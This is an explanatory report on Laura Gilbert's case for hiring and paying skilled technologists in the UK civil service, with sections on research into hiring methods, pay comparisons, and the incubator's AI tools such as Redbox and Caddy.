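# Laura Gilbert on technical talent and in-house capability in the UK civil service

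## Who Laura Gilbert is and what Gilbert argues

Laura Gilbert is a British data scientist and former civil servant. She worked in 10 Downing Street, the prime minister's office, from September 2020 to January 2025 and founded two technical teams there. One, 10DS, supplies the prime minister's staff with data and analysis. The other is the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (the incubator, or i.AI), whose engineers build AI tools for public services.

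Gilbert argues that the British government employs too few technologists, meaning people who can themselves design, build and assess software or data systems. Without them, Gilbert argues, officials hire the wrong people, overpay for the wrong products and keep funding failed projects. Gilbert's remedy is to employ engineers good enough for the technology industry and let them build. Most of this argument would also apply to ordinary software such as payroll systems, but Gilbert thinks AI makes staffing mistakes more harmful.

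### Career and posts

Gilbert came to government from outside. According to the London School of Economics profile *Dr Laura Gilbert*, she earned a doctorate in particle physics and grid computing at Oxford, spent three years as a quantitative analyst in finance, and then was the hands-on chief technology officer of a medical technology company for a decade, from its start-up days until its sale. She also worked briefly in defence intelligence.

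Gilbert gave the fullest account of what came next in her testimony to MPs on 25 March 2025, recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). She told them that when she arrived as No. 10's first director of data science, decision-makers worked from Excel spreadsheets and occasionally from photographs of tables. 10DS replaced these with about 8,000 live data feeds. The number of feeds does not show whether decisions improved, and Gilbert did not give the MPs a measure of that.

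In January 2023 Gilbert also started Evidence House, a programme of technical training and hackathons for civil servants. The Ellison Institute of Technology's profile *Dr Laura Gilbert* puts the training at around 1,800 hours. At one conference 500 officials brought laptops to learn the programming language Python.

The incubator followed in late 2023. ITPro's *UK Government starts to recruit Incubator for AI team* covered its launch alongside a speech by Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, who wanted AI to do some of the summarising and compiling of official documents. Gilbert had planned for 70 people. By mid-2026 the team had about 60, according to the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's *About us*. They were mostly engineers, with designers, product managers and a few civil service strategists. Most had come from outside the civil service.

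Gilbert left in January 2025 and took charge of AI for Government, a joint venture of the Ellison Institute (a research organisation in Oxford) and the Tony Blair Institute (the former prime minister's policy and advisory organisation). She also advised the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) one day a week.

Some of these posts may have ended. *Dr Laura Gilbert*, a profile last updated on 1 April 2026 by the public research funder UKRI, lists her as Senior Director of AI at the Tony Blair Institute, a visiting professor at LSE and a council member of the Economic and Social Research Council. It doesn't mention the Ellison Institute or DSIT, though the Ellison Institute's own profile still listed both roles in late 2025. The advisory post cannot have continued in its old form, because DSIT closed in July 2026. It is unclear whether the Ellison post has ended.

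Both employers have taken money from Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, an American company that sells databases and cloud computing to governments, including the UK's. Ellison founded and funds the institute in Oxford, and his foundation is a major donor to the Tony Blair Institute. In 2025 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with the New Statesman, put the foundation's gifts and pledges to the Tony Blair Institute since 2021 at more than £250 million. Former staff told the reporters that the institute had promoted Oracle's interests to governments it advised. The institute says that it and Oracle are separate organisations and that it keeps its intellectual independence whoever the donor is.

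In December 2024, while still in Downing Street, Gilbert told an interviewer for Global Government Forum's *Scaling AI* (2024) that government should become "a much better customer" and build far more of its technology in house. The core of the argument is therefore older than the Ellison-funded posts. It also does not obviously favour a company like Oracle. Building more in house would take some business from sellers of finished software, although in-house teams would still need databases and cloud computing from suppliers.

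### How the civil service is staffed

Civil servants work in departments, each under a minister, and belong to professions such as policy, finance, operational delivery or digital and data. An older idea, that an able official can do any job, survives alongside the professions. Generalists move between policy and management posts, and the people in charge of technical work have often been generalists. Gilbert told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that when she applied to a leadership programme, the last interview question was whether she would learn to run policy teams, since a director general must be able to. She answered that she would be terrible at it and that the system ought to change instead.

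The government also has a digital centre, which sets standards and builds shared services for all departments. Its main body is the Government Digital Service (GDS), whose best-known product, GOV.UK, replaced more than 1,800 separate government sites. The centre's weakness is that departments run their own systems. Gilbert described both 10DS and the incubator as central teams trying to reach into departments, where some officials felt threatened by newcomers with political backing.

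The incubator began in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the others, and reported to No. 10. After the July 2024 election, the new government moved it to DSIT. In January 2025 it merged with GDS and two other bodies to form an enlarged GDS within DSIT, according to the government's page on the *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*.

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), GDS went to an expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, while AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector went to the Cabinet Office. Lord Vallance chairs a new AI Taskforce that works alongside No. 10 at the centre of government. The announcement did not name the incubator. As part of GDS, it would have gone to the culture department by default, but the Cabinet Office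 is now responsible for getting AI into public services, which is the incubator's work.

MPs had warned about this sort of change seven weeks earlier. In *Rewiring the state* (2026), published on 3 June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that the 2024 move had caused delays which, with shifting priorities, had "hamstrung" the government's digital plans. The committee thought the Cabinet Office should have housed the digital centre all along, but that it was too late in the parliament to move it back. Trendall (2026), in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, reported that the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, then warned that the break-up would fragment policy and take time away from it. On the centre's location, Gilbert had told the MPs in 2025 that with the right backing it "does not matter where it sits". That may be true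 of a settled team, but it is harder to believe of one that has changed departments this often.

DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025) reports over £26 billion of public spending on digital technology in 2023 and 97,000 digital and data staff, including contractors. Those figures include the NHS, the police and local councils. Central government has about 30,000 of the staff, according to Civil Service World's *Growing digital profession will help government shed 7,000 contractors, Little tells MPs*.

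In April 2025 the then prime minister promised that one civil servant in ten would work in a technology or digital role by 2030. *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, reported that the share rose from 4.9% to 5.2% between April and October 2025, or to 5.7% with cyber security and some other roles included. If the share kept rising by 0.3 points every half-year, it would be between 8% and 9% at the end of 2030. One half-year is thin evidence for a trend, but the pace would have to increase to reach 10%.

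### The argument

A target like this counts people by role. Gilbert told the same MPs that she worried about whether those people would have real digital skills, asking "Would Google hire them". She said that many people in quite senior digital and data posts were not technologists in her sense of the word, and that she would not hire them. Before DSIT took in the digital teams in 2024, it had 2,200 staff, of whom 100 claimed some degree of technical skill.

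Some of this is one manager's opinion of colleagues, which nobody can check, but the government's own review reached a similar conclusion. DSIT found that the digital workforce had too many project managers and other non-technical staff relative to software developers and other technical staff. The civil service has about two technical staff for every non-technical one, compared with four to one in high-performing private companies.

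Gilbert traces several problems to the shortage, and in each one someone without technical knowledge has to judge something technical and can't. In hiring, for example, a candidate can fill a CV with the right jargon, and the usual civil service interview, which asks for examples of past behaviour, won't reveal whether they have the skills. A department that lacks technologists therefore has no good way of recognising one, which perpetuates the shortage. The incubator set its engineers a coding test instead of relying on that kind of interview.

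Soon after joining, Gilbert was given a day to read and sign off a 200-page data strategy. She declined because she thought it would not solve the problem within five years, and she told the MPs in 2025 that it hadn't. Over about four years she saw roughly £250 million go into data infrastructure programmes, much of it for little value. She gave that figure from memory and named no programmes, so it is best read as an insider's estimate.

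In Computing's *Government tech plans at risk from lack of civil service talent*, Gilbert warned that suppliers can exploit officials' lack of technical knowledge to charge multiples of the real cost. She proposed that people who have built systems should be available when officials draw up contracts.

The last consequence is that government cannot stop failing projects. Gilbert told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that some projects had not worked for five years and still had funding. She wanted government to run more like a hedge fund, with some safe investments and some risky ones, and to stop funding those that fail. Stopping a project requires someone to measure results as well as technical skill, and by Gilbert's rough recollection government evaluated only about 8% of its major spending in 2019 and around half by 2025.

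Gilbert argues that government should recruit engineers who could hold the same job at Microsoft or a start-up, perhaps for a two-year "tour of duty" before they return to industry, and let them build things themselves. Early on, policy experts advised her to hire at least two "Whitehall sherpas" for every technologist, generalists who would translate for them. She refused, preferring engineers who could explain their own work. She also argues that the engineers should publish their code so that the public can see what government is making, a policy she calls "radical transparency".

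Gilbert is sceptical of the cheaper option of retraining existing government staff. She thinks people from any background can become AI engineers, but only if they have the aptitude and really want to, and that mass courses (a "sheep dip") produce no measurable improvement. This seems slightly at odds with Evidence House, which trained hundreds of civil servants. It makes more sense if the training is meant only to help officials prototype an idea and know whom to ask, not to turn them into engineers.

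### Where others disagree

Richard Pope, the first product manager of GOV.UK, gave evidence alongside Gilbert and was more positive about civil service staff. Pope said every sizeable department now has really good digital people, "certainly at the practitioner level". That qualification resolves much of their disagreement, since Gilbert's sharpest complaints concern seniority. DSIT sided with Gilbert on leadership, saying that most non-digital leaders in the public sector lack the technical expertise to run programmes that depend on technology.

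Staffing is less clearly the main cause of the public sector's digital problems. Technology programmes in the government's portfolio of major projects are 60% more likely than other projects to carry a red rating, which means that successful delivery is highly at risk. But the review that reported this traced the public sector's digital problems to five root causes: talent, leadership, structure, measurement and funding. Better engineers would not by themselves give a department a longer-term budget or a reason to share its systems. Gilbert partly concedes this, since she asked MPs for a skilled team that also had power, money and long time horizons.

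Gilbert's best example of policy failure, in *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026), is Transforming Rehabilitation, a 2014 reform that handed many probation cases to 21 private companies and paid them by results. Reoffending data takes two years to arrive and nobody can attribute it to a single provider, so the contracts paid for something the ministry could not adequately measure. Ending them early cost £467 million. Gilbert argues that in almost every such failure, nobody asked the people who have to deliver the policy. But by her own account, probation staff did object and the ministry went ahead anyway, so the problem was their lack of authority rather than a lack of knowledge.

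### Why Gilbert thinks it urgent

At the State of Open Con conference in London in early 2025, Gilbert said that the biggest AI risk for government was "not doing it". The Stack's *UK.gov wants an almost open license for public AI projects* reported Gilbert's argument that public services, above all the NHS, are under such strain that failing to invest in AI and do it well would be a disservice to the people who rely on them.

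The strength of this argument depends on how much AI can save. The government's headline estimate is that fully digitising public services would save £45 billion a year. Gilbert told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the method was sound but the result was still a guess. She said there would be some easy gains at first, then many small ones that might not be worth the effort. She would rather have a list of 15 to 25 specific things to achieve. Pope objected that ministers had let AI become a synonym for savings, when ordinary good design often achieves them. Pope's example was a planning system for local councils that had saved officials a great deal of time and, as far as Pope knew, contained no AI.

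Gilbert wants government to move quickly, but only if it does the work "really, really well", which takes skilled staff. She told the MPs that AI systems turn out unethical because the people who built them lacked the skill to do it properly. But skill was not enough in one case from the incubator's early days, when the team had piloted and evaluated a tool that the prime minister, the secretary of state and the responsible director general all wanted. The department's own digital and data team did not want it, "and they won".

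## Hiring and paying AI engineers

Gilbert thinks government can get good engineers if it tests whether candidates can do the work and pays them enough to take the job. She tried both at the incubator, which hired people from companies such as Microsoft and IBM but never reached its planned size while she ran it. Research on hiring supports her methods less clearly than she suggested.

### The coding test

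Civil service interviewers usually ask about broad behaviours. 10DS's *No10 AI Engineer*, a job advert from summer 2026, lists four, including "Delivering at Pace" and "Seeing the Big Picture". A candidate might describe how they rescued a late project. The panel would learn something about how that person works, but a candidate who can't program could give an equally good answer.

Gilbert told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in March 2025 about the incubator's alternative hiring process. Applicants whose CVs showed the right experience sat a four-hour test. The incubator gave them some data, an API (an interface that lets one program use another) and a problem, and asked them to solve it however they wanted by building some kind of app. Assessors then read the code and asked questions about it, such as which model the candidate had used and why. They judged the app, how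 the candidate had built it and how well the candidate explained it.

The questions matter as much as the app, because a candidate who copied code or had an AI tool write it would struggle to defend the choices in it. Copied or AI-written code is more of a risk now that the incubator lets people take the test at home. The incubator's advert *Applied AI Engineer* lists a short conversation, a take-home technical test, an interview reviewing that test and up to two more interviews.

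Asking candidates to explain their work also let Gilbert do without "Whitehall sherpas" to translate for the engineers. The incubator now employs a few civil service strategists who do part of that job, and it promises engineers help with strategy and delivery so that they can concentrate on building. It still has far fewer than two generalists for every technologist.

Gilbert also hired private secretaries, the officials who organise a senior person's work, by having them do a sample of the work. She gave candidates five briefs and asked them to make a day pack, the bundle of papers for one day's business, because that was the job. So she objects to the usual interview for non-technical posts too, and would rather watch candidates do the work than hear them describe it.

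The coding test does not stop generalists from being put in charge of technical work. Gilbert told the MPs that a vacant senior technical post often goes to someone who has been the director general of something else. A coding test would be a poor way to assess candidates for these posts, because the job is mostly deciding what to fund and whose advice to trust. Gilbert did not propose an equivalent test for leaders. She also gave no figures comparing her recruits' performance with that of people hired in the usual way, so her standard for digital staff, "Would Google hire them", remains a matter of judgement.

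### What research on hiring shows

For decades, psychologists have compared people's scores on a hiring method with how well they do the job. They express the result as a correlation, called the method's validity, where 0 means the score predicts nothing and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set the results of their 2022 re-analysis beside the 1998 estimates that the field had relied on. The last column gives a pessimistic figure, which the researchers expect the validity to exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

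| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Pessimistic figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | -0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | -0.07 |

Some of the estimates changed because of newer data, and others fell because the researchers challenged a statistical correction. If an employer hires only people who score well on a test, their scores are bunched together, and the test looks less predictive than it would be among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between scores and job performance upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had chosen in some other way, so there was little bunching to correct for. Earlier analyses had applied the large correction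 to those studies too. Some psychologists think the new method corrects too little, though much of that dispute is about tests of general mental ability.

The work-sample test was at the top of this table in 1998, and Gilbert could have cited it with confidence then, but the structured interview is now at the top. In a structured interview, the panel asks every candidate the same job-related questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale, which is roughly what the civil service tries to do. Sackett and colleagues treat "tell me about a time when" questions as a way of sampling how someone does the job, though a less direct one than a work-sample test. Their figures don't support the idea that behaviour-based interviews are useless.

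They do support a weaker version of Gilbert's claim. The averages cover many kinds of jobs, and the methods that do best are those designed around a particular job, whereas "Seeing the Big Picture" could apply to almost any. Structured interview results also vary more between settings, and their pessimistic figure is slightly worse than that of work-sample tests. The incubator never relied on a work sample alone, because it also questioned candidates about their code, which is close to a job knowledge test.

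Combining selection methods usually predicts performance better than using one, which suggests that the civil service should keep its interview and add a technical test. 10DS, the first team Gilbert founded, now gives applicants for its AI engineering roles a technical assessment. Those who pass have an interview on both behaviours and technical skills.

Work-sample tests have a drawback that Gilbert didn't discuss with the MPs. On average, White candidates scored 0.67 standard deviations higher than Black candidates on these tests, compared with 0.23 on structured interviews. An employer that relied mainly on a coding test might therefore hire a less diverse team.

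### Pay

In 2025 MPs found that 70% of government bodies had difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills, according to the IET's *UK plans for AI-powered civil service risk collapse under outdated tech* (2025).

Gilbert accepts that government cannot match industry salaries. She aims to pay enough that people "do not feel stupid for taking the job", an approach she credits to advice from the senior official Emily Lawson. Engineers on a third of their industry salary, she says, would have to explain to their families why they can't afford a holiday. Gilbert thinks that if the salary is within about 30% of industry's, some people, especially young people, will come because they want to improve public services. She also calls the pension attractive.

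How much the pension narrows the pay gap depends on what the private employer contributes and how much of the government salary is pensionable. Suppose an engineer could earn £120,000 in industry and government offers £84,000, which is 30% less. Government departments add an employer pension contribution of 28.97%. In the table, the private employer contributes either nothing or 5% of salary. In the last row, only £44,195 of the government salary counts towards the pension. This is the lowest base salary in the incubator's advert, and the incubator makes no pension contribution on the "technical allowance" it adds to base pay.

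| What is counted | Government | Industry | Government pays less by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | £84,000 | £120,000 | 30% |
| Pension on all government pay, none in industry | £108,335 | £120,000 | 10% |
| Pension on all government pay, 5% in industry | £108,335 | £126,000 | 14% |
| Pension on £44,195 of government pay, 5% in industry | £96,803 | £126,000 | 23% |

So the pension could close two-thirds of the gap or less than a quarter of it. The allowance also makes government jobs hard to compare. An incubator engineer on £85,000 gets a pension contribution of about £12,800, while a 10DS engineer on £73,690 gets £21,347. The incubator engineer's salary is over £11,000 higher, but salary and pension together are worth only about £2,800 more.

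The civil service pension pays an income only in retirement, so it may matter little to an engineer who is 28 and plans to leave in two years. In *Recruiting and Retaining Civil Service Technologists*, Jarnecki and Buckley (2025), researchers at the defence think tank RUSI, proposed letting digital staff give up some of the employer's pension contribution for a higher salary. They also wanted departments to include allowances in advertised salaries, because a low base figure can put people off.

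The incubator's average salary was £67,300 in 2024–25, according to a September 2025 Financial Times report retold in Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025). That was almost double the civil service median of £35,680, but by Gilbert's 30% rule it would be enough only for someone who could earn up to about £96,000 in industry. The average covers the whole team, so engineers may well have earned more.

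The incubator's more recent offers to engineers mostly fall between £85,000 and £145,000. By the same rule of a 30% pay cut, the top salary would suit someone who could earn about £207,000 elsewhere. That is competitive with many technology companies but not with the leading AI labs. Fudzilla put OpenAI software engineers' pay at between $238,000 and $1.34 million. The incubator asks candidates for senior posts to have experience at "a frontier lab or similar leading organisation", and most of those people would take a cut far larger than 30%.

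Elsewhere in the civil service, technologists earn much less. Jarnecki and Buckley found that median pay was £43,350 in the digital profession and £48,790 in policy. They did not adjust for seniority, so this doesn't show that policy officials earn more at the same level. The AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, paid around double the usual £78,000 maximum for digital staff at one middle-management grade. It could do so because government classed its salaries as research and development spending, which is exempt from the normal pay limits. Those limits are therefore partly a choice, but paying all 30,000 digital staff £81,000 each would cost £2.4 billion a year, about 15% of the civil service's salary bill.

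### The hiring freeze

The incubator also had trouble filling the posts it could pay for. Gilbert told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that hiring stopped when the 2024 election was called and took about eight months to restart. She blamed the team's strong political backing, which had helped it in other ways. The freeze came before she had found people with some of the skills she needed, and it put a lot of pressure on existing staff.

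In *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 3 September 2024, the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that the team had the equivalent of 43 full-time staff out of a planned 70. Five weeks later Clark said that recruitment would "resume shortly". The team had 46 employees by June 2025 and about 60 a year later.

The freeze doesn't explain all of this. An eight-month freeze starting when the election was called in May 2024 would have ended in January 2025, yet the team was only slightly larger in June 2025 than in September 2024. Some of the new recruits may have replaced people who left.

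In the year to March 2025 the incubator spent £5 million of its £12 million budget, Fudzilla reported, and DSIT attributed the underspend mainly to delays in recruitment. When the newspaper's story appeared, the department said it did not recognise "these claims about hiring issues", which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. A source told the newspaper that recent posts had attracted nearly 250 applications, so the incubator doesn't seem to have lacked applicants. It may have lacked good ones at the salaries it offered, or just been slow to hire.

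### Tours of duty

Gilbert once thought of the civil service as a possible career, but found it very difficult for a technologist to rise in it. She came to prefer a two-year "tour of duty", which she thought would also look good on an engineer's CV. She said many of these engineers already have "a bit of money on the side".

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence now hires engineers on 24-month contracts. It says some former staff have gone to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while others have stayed in the public sector, at the NHS and the Ministry of Justice. The drawback of fixed-term contracts is that somebody else has to maintain what these engineers build.

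10DS runs a shorter version, the No10 Innovation Fellowship, which usually lasts 6 to 12 months and pays £85,000 to £150,000. Applicants take a technical test of about four hours, present their answer and later go through a code review. The process takes two to three weeks from first call to final interview. By mid-2024 the scheme had brought in 14 technologists, according to its *Meet Our Fellows*, and had lent some of them to the incubator and the AI Safety Institute. Someone who wants to build AI in Downing Street can apply for the fellowship or for an ordinary post, which involves questions about behaviours and has a likely starting salary of £73,690.

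In 2026 No. 10 began to expand the scheme. Eoin Mulgrew, who runs it at 10DS, described the plan in his talk *Rewiring the State* at that year's AI Engineer Europe conference, before DSIT closed in July. (The MPs' report of the same name is unrelated.) He described a new team, a "small insurgent unit" with a mandate from No. 10 to go into departments. It hires only outsiders, pays market rates "within reason" and accepts about 0.7% or 0.8% of applicants, though such a low rate mostly reflects the large number of people who applied.

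As an example of what such people can do, Mulgrew said the Cabinet Office had been about to pay a law firm £1.5 million to analyse every statute in force. Instead, one engineer worked with its in-house lawyers for a couple of weeks and built a tool that they can rerun whenever the law changes. The talk was a recruitment pitch, and Mulgrew offered no evidence on how accurate the tool's analysis is. Mulgrew did acknowledge the model's limits, calling it "a hack to get around the system" and saying that a small team could not change government quickly enough by itself.

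Industry has paid for one scheme directly. Horton (2025), in *Meta funds $1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government*, reported that Meta had funded the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, to place experts in the incubator for 12 months from January 2026. The Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) listed possible projects, including assistants that process sensitive documents entirely on government systems. The fellows were to work with open-source models and publish what they made. Meta was a major publisher of open models, so it stood to gain if government learned to build on them. But government could switch to another company's open model, so the gift is less worrying than one tied to a single product.

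### Retraining and its defenders

These schemes are tiny compared with the government's target of one civil servant in ten in a digital role by 2030. Gilbert doubts that retraining existing staff, the obvious way to get larger numbers, produces engineers. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a government plan to turn digital professionals into machine-learning engineers worried her. She thought that someone who does excellent user research, for example, should keep doing it, because government needs that too.

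Gilbert also criticised One Big Thing, an annual training drive for the whole civil service. The year its subject was data, government paid a consultancy what she called "quite a lot of money" to make videos in which officials followed a little arrow. "People do not learn from watching videos," she said. For AI, she would give officials a device, show them how to draft a policy paper with it and have them check that the result was right. That would be a sensible way to teach people to use AI, but not to build it.

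Gilbert's objection to having retrained staff build AI is partly ethical, since she blames unethical AI on a lack of skill: "People never do that on purpose." This is plausible for some failures, such as when an inexperienced engineer doesn't notice that a model makes more mistakes about one group than another. But a minister may ask for something unfair, and a skilled team could build it exactly as requested. Better engineers could prevent that only if they were in a position to refuse.

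Hiring people with aptitude and training them on the job is a middle way between mass courses and hiring only finished experts. In its 2026 advert, 10DS told applicants it cared more about aptitude and attitude than existing expertise, and offered the right person "significant on-the-job training". Gilbert could accept this, since her condition for retraining was that people have the aptitude and want to do it. But a hard coding test would screen out many of these people. Sackett and colleagues point out that work-sample tests don't suit jobs whose skills people learn after they are hired.

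Richard Pope thought better of existing staff than Gilbert did, and gave the Department for Work and Pensions as an example. It got on badly with GDS at first, but Pope thought it now had perhaps the strongest team in the public sector for building digital services. He had worked on universal credit, the department's main digital benefit, so he was not a neutral judge. Still, the example suggests that a large department can build its own skills over several years. Gilbert agreed that there were "pockets of real excellence", and Pope was counting designers and researchers as well as engineers. They disagreed mainly about how common such excellence was, and neither gave the MPs a measure of it.

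Rachel Coldicutt, who runs the research firm Careful Industries, spoke to the same MPs later that morning. Coldicutt named no one but said it had become normal for people in technology roles to call a service unfit for purpose. In Coldicutt's 30 years of experience, digital change depends on trust, which never develops if one group starts by saying another is not "able to do the job". The people who do a job usually know at once what would make it faster, and Coldicutt thought working around them often takes longer than asking them.

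This is a good objection to how Gilbert talks about colleagues, and it may help explain why one department's digital team blocked a tool the prime minister wanted. It is a weaker objection to her hiring test, because an employer has to judge whether applicants can do the job and can do so rigorously without telling existing staff they are no good. The engineers Mulgrew places in No. 10's policy and legal teams first watch how those teams work and then design tools with them, which is close to what Coldicutt asked for.

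## Building tools in the open: Redbox and the incubator's other software

The incubator's best-known tool was Redbox, an AI assistant that helped civil servants read and draft official documents. More than 6,000 of them had used it by the time the incubator retired it in December 2025. By then, government already had similar assistants from Microsoft and Google. A minister announced the closure of three more tools in spring 2026. The tools that have lasted do narrower jobs, or belong to departments that took the incubator's published code and developed it themselves.

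### How Redbox worked

Redbox began at an Evidence House hackathon. Gilbert told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that private office staff, who run the offices of ministers and senior officials, suggested the idea and built a prototype with engineers. Other public bodies lent people to the project. NHS England's *Redbox Copilot* says its team mainly worked on making the model give references for its statements and checking that these came through correctly. Laing's *Generative AI in government* (2024) says the Department for Business and Trade sent someone to Downing Street to work on Redbox.

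The prototype used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from passages that a search has just found instead of relying only on its training. The Department for Business and Trade's *DBT*, a transparency record for that department's version of Redbox, gives the fullest account of the steps:

1. The software splits each uploaded document into passages.
2. A model made by Amazon turns every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
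3. When a user types a request, the software works out whether they want a summary, a search or a chat.
4. It then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the request. The team set the minimum at a cosine similarity of 0.65, where 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction.
5. The language model Claude 3 Sonnet receives the request together with those passages and writes an answer, with references to the documents.

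A high minimum keeps out irrelevant passages, but it can also exclude one that answers the question in unexpected words. The references show users where an answer came from but don't guarantee that it reflects the passage accurately, so the department told users to check.

The incubator's own version became simpler. In its April 2025 transparency record, DSIT described Redbox as "the thinnest possible wrapper" around commercial language models. The engineers had found that detailed built-in instructions helped with some tasks but produced confusing answers on others. Users could choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

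DSIT's record lists no external supplier, so the incubator built Redbox without contractors. But Redbox, like some of the incubator's other tools, ran on Amazon's cloud and depended on other companies' models. A Guardian report, *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*, found through a freedom of information request that three of those other tools used OpenAI models. ("Humphrey", after the official in the comedy *Yes, Minister*, is the government's name for a set of these tools.) Offering several models made it easier for the government to drop any one AI company, but it still needed at least one.

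### Who used it

The incubator built Redbox because officials had no language model they could use with documents marked Official-Sensitive, and the Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT. By February 2025, Redbox had 2,000 users in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and No. 10, and was gaining about 150 a week. Users uploaded 7,000 documents that month, an average of three or four each. DSIT noted that some people used the chat without ever uploading a document, and worried that they would treat Redbox as a search engine, although it couldn't search the internet. These users wanted a general chatbot, which was the part of Redbox that other companies could most easily replace.

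Redbox handled 150,000 chats and 1.3 million messages over its life, according to the incubator's page *Building better government*. That averages about 25 chats per user, so either most people used it occasionally or a few used it a lot.

There is less evidence on whether Redbox helped. Researchers for Global Government Forum's *Digital Leaders Study 2024* gave it material they had already analysed by hand, and thought the results generally good, "though with some poorer answers". The Department for Business and Trade began with 15 people over three months. Laing (2024), in *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT*, quoted a policy adviser who said Redbox had found valid themes in some evidence but missed one the adviser was looking for. A larger trial followed with about 200 people, around 50 of whom used the tool on a given day. The department's *Understanding the evaluation's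 role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025) set out a plan to survey them before and after they got access, and to have them keep a diary for a week. Diaries can show what people use a tool for, but they are a weak way to measure time saved, because people have to guess how long the task would otherwise have taken.

Neither transparency record gives a cost for Redbox, so it is hard to say whether it was good value.

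### Radical transparency

Under Gilbert's policy of "radical transparency", the incubator published its code and its engineers blogged about what they were building. She told MPs that she wanted a "two-way conversation with the public", to reassure people that government was building these tools for their benefit. She also wanted other public bodies to reuse the code. Inside government, she used hackathons to let officials see how engineers worked and try it themselves.

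The policy's clearest success has been reuse. The trade department got Redbox running on its own systems in a month, which Laing said was possible only because the code was open, though the department also had help from workshops and a secondment. The Ministry of Justice turned the code for Minute, the incubator's tool for transcribing and summarising meetings, into Justice Transcribe, which 1,000 probation officers had by October 2025. Early results suggested that it halved the time they spent on notes, according to the incubator's page *Building better frontline services*. The housing ministry is adapting the same code for councils.

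Publishing code seems unlikely to reassure the public, since very few people can read it. Publishing results, including bad ones, seems more likely to earn trust, and the incubator did this with Medguard. Its engineers had hoped to build a tool to help pharmacists spot dangerous combinations of medicines, but the available data wasn't good enough, so they instead published a study of how an AI system performed on real NHS records. In 277 cases reviewed by experts, the system caught every known prescribing problem but raised false alarms for 17% of patients. It both found all the relevant problems and recommended the right action in only 46.9% of cases. The report included 45 detailed cases showing where the system failed and why, which a company selling such a product would have had little reason to publish.

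### The resale of Redbox

In February 2025 Gilbert described a drawback of publishing code openly to the State of Open Con conference. Soon after the incubator released the Redbox code, a company "repackaged it and then sold it back into government", The Stack reported. She did not name the company or the buyer, or give a price. She was also uneasy that foreign governments and companies could use software that British taxpayers had paid for.

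Gilbert proposed a licence that was "not fully open". Anyone could read the code and experiment with it, and public bodies, charities and people creating economic value in the UK could use it. For other commercial uses, she wanted taxpayers to get a share of the money.

Amanda Brock, the head of OpenUK, which represents the open technology industry, said that her organisation could support the effort but that the result would not be open source. In open source, she said, "Anyone can use it for any purpose, and you enable ..." The dispute is partly about a name, but it has practical consequences. Lawyers already know the standard open-source licences, whereas a department or charity would have to work out what a new one allowed. A badly drafted ban on commercial use could also have hindered the contractors from 6point6, part of Accenture, who were among the developers adapting the trade department's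 version of Redbox.

The licence also probably wouldn't have prevented the resale, because a British company could have argued that selling Redbox to a department created economic value in the UK. The resale seems to me more a failure of procurement than of licensing. The company may have added useful hosting or support, but the code was free, and a buyer with its own engineers would have known that.

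When Gilbert described the proposal, a working group was discussing it with counterparts abroad, including Canada's Vector Institute, an AI research organisation. The proposal seems to have gone no further. The incubator has since continued to publish open-source code. In June 2026 it offered cash, computing power and technical support to the strongest open-source projects from a hackathon that DSIT held with the chipmaker Nvidia.

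### Caddy, and the tool a department refused

Caddy helps advisers at Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice on problems such as debt, benefits and housing. An adviser types in a client's question, and Caddy searches GOV.UK and the charity's own guidance and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor approves, edits or rejects the draft before the adviser uses it to help the client, who never deals with Caddy directly.

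Gilbert told MPs that the incubator had built Caddy with Citizens Advice, but the charity seems to have started it. *Building Caddy* (2025), an interview-style account published by SCVO, Scotland's umbrella body for charities, credits Citizens Advice in Greater Manchester with building it. The first prototype took about four weeks. A sturdier version took another year, because people gave it roughly two days a week and the project had no direct funding. The incubator joined in 2024 to help make it usable by other advice organisations.

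Gilbert also said that case resolutions had "gone up by about 60%". The incubator's published summary of its randomised controlled trial, *Caddy*, gives a slightly lower figure: advisers with the tool were 1.5 times more likely to resolve a client's issue, an increase of 50%. She may have had a different analysis in mind, or mixed up two results, since Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* reports that response times in the six-office pilot fell by 60%, from ten minutes to four. The difference between 50% and 60% may not mean much, because the published summary doesn't give the number of advisers or a margin of error.

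Supervisors could pass on 80% of Caddy's answers without changes, and advisers who had it were twice as likely to say they felt confident in their advice. The other 20% show why the charity kept the human check. Caddy did badly with vague questions, and its two sources didn't always cover specialised benefit or debt cases. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves because waiting for a supervisor held them up.

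Caddy had a willing partner, but a department's digital team blocked another tool that the prime minister wanted. Gilbert did not name the tool or the department, but said that the tool worked and that the department would probably never introduce it.

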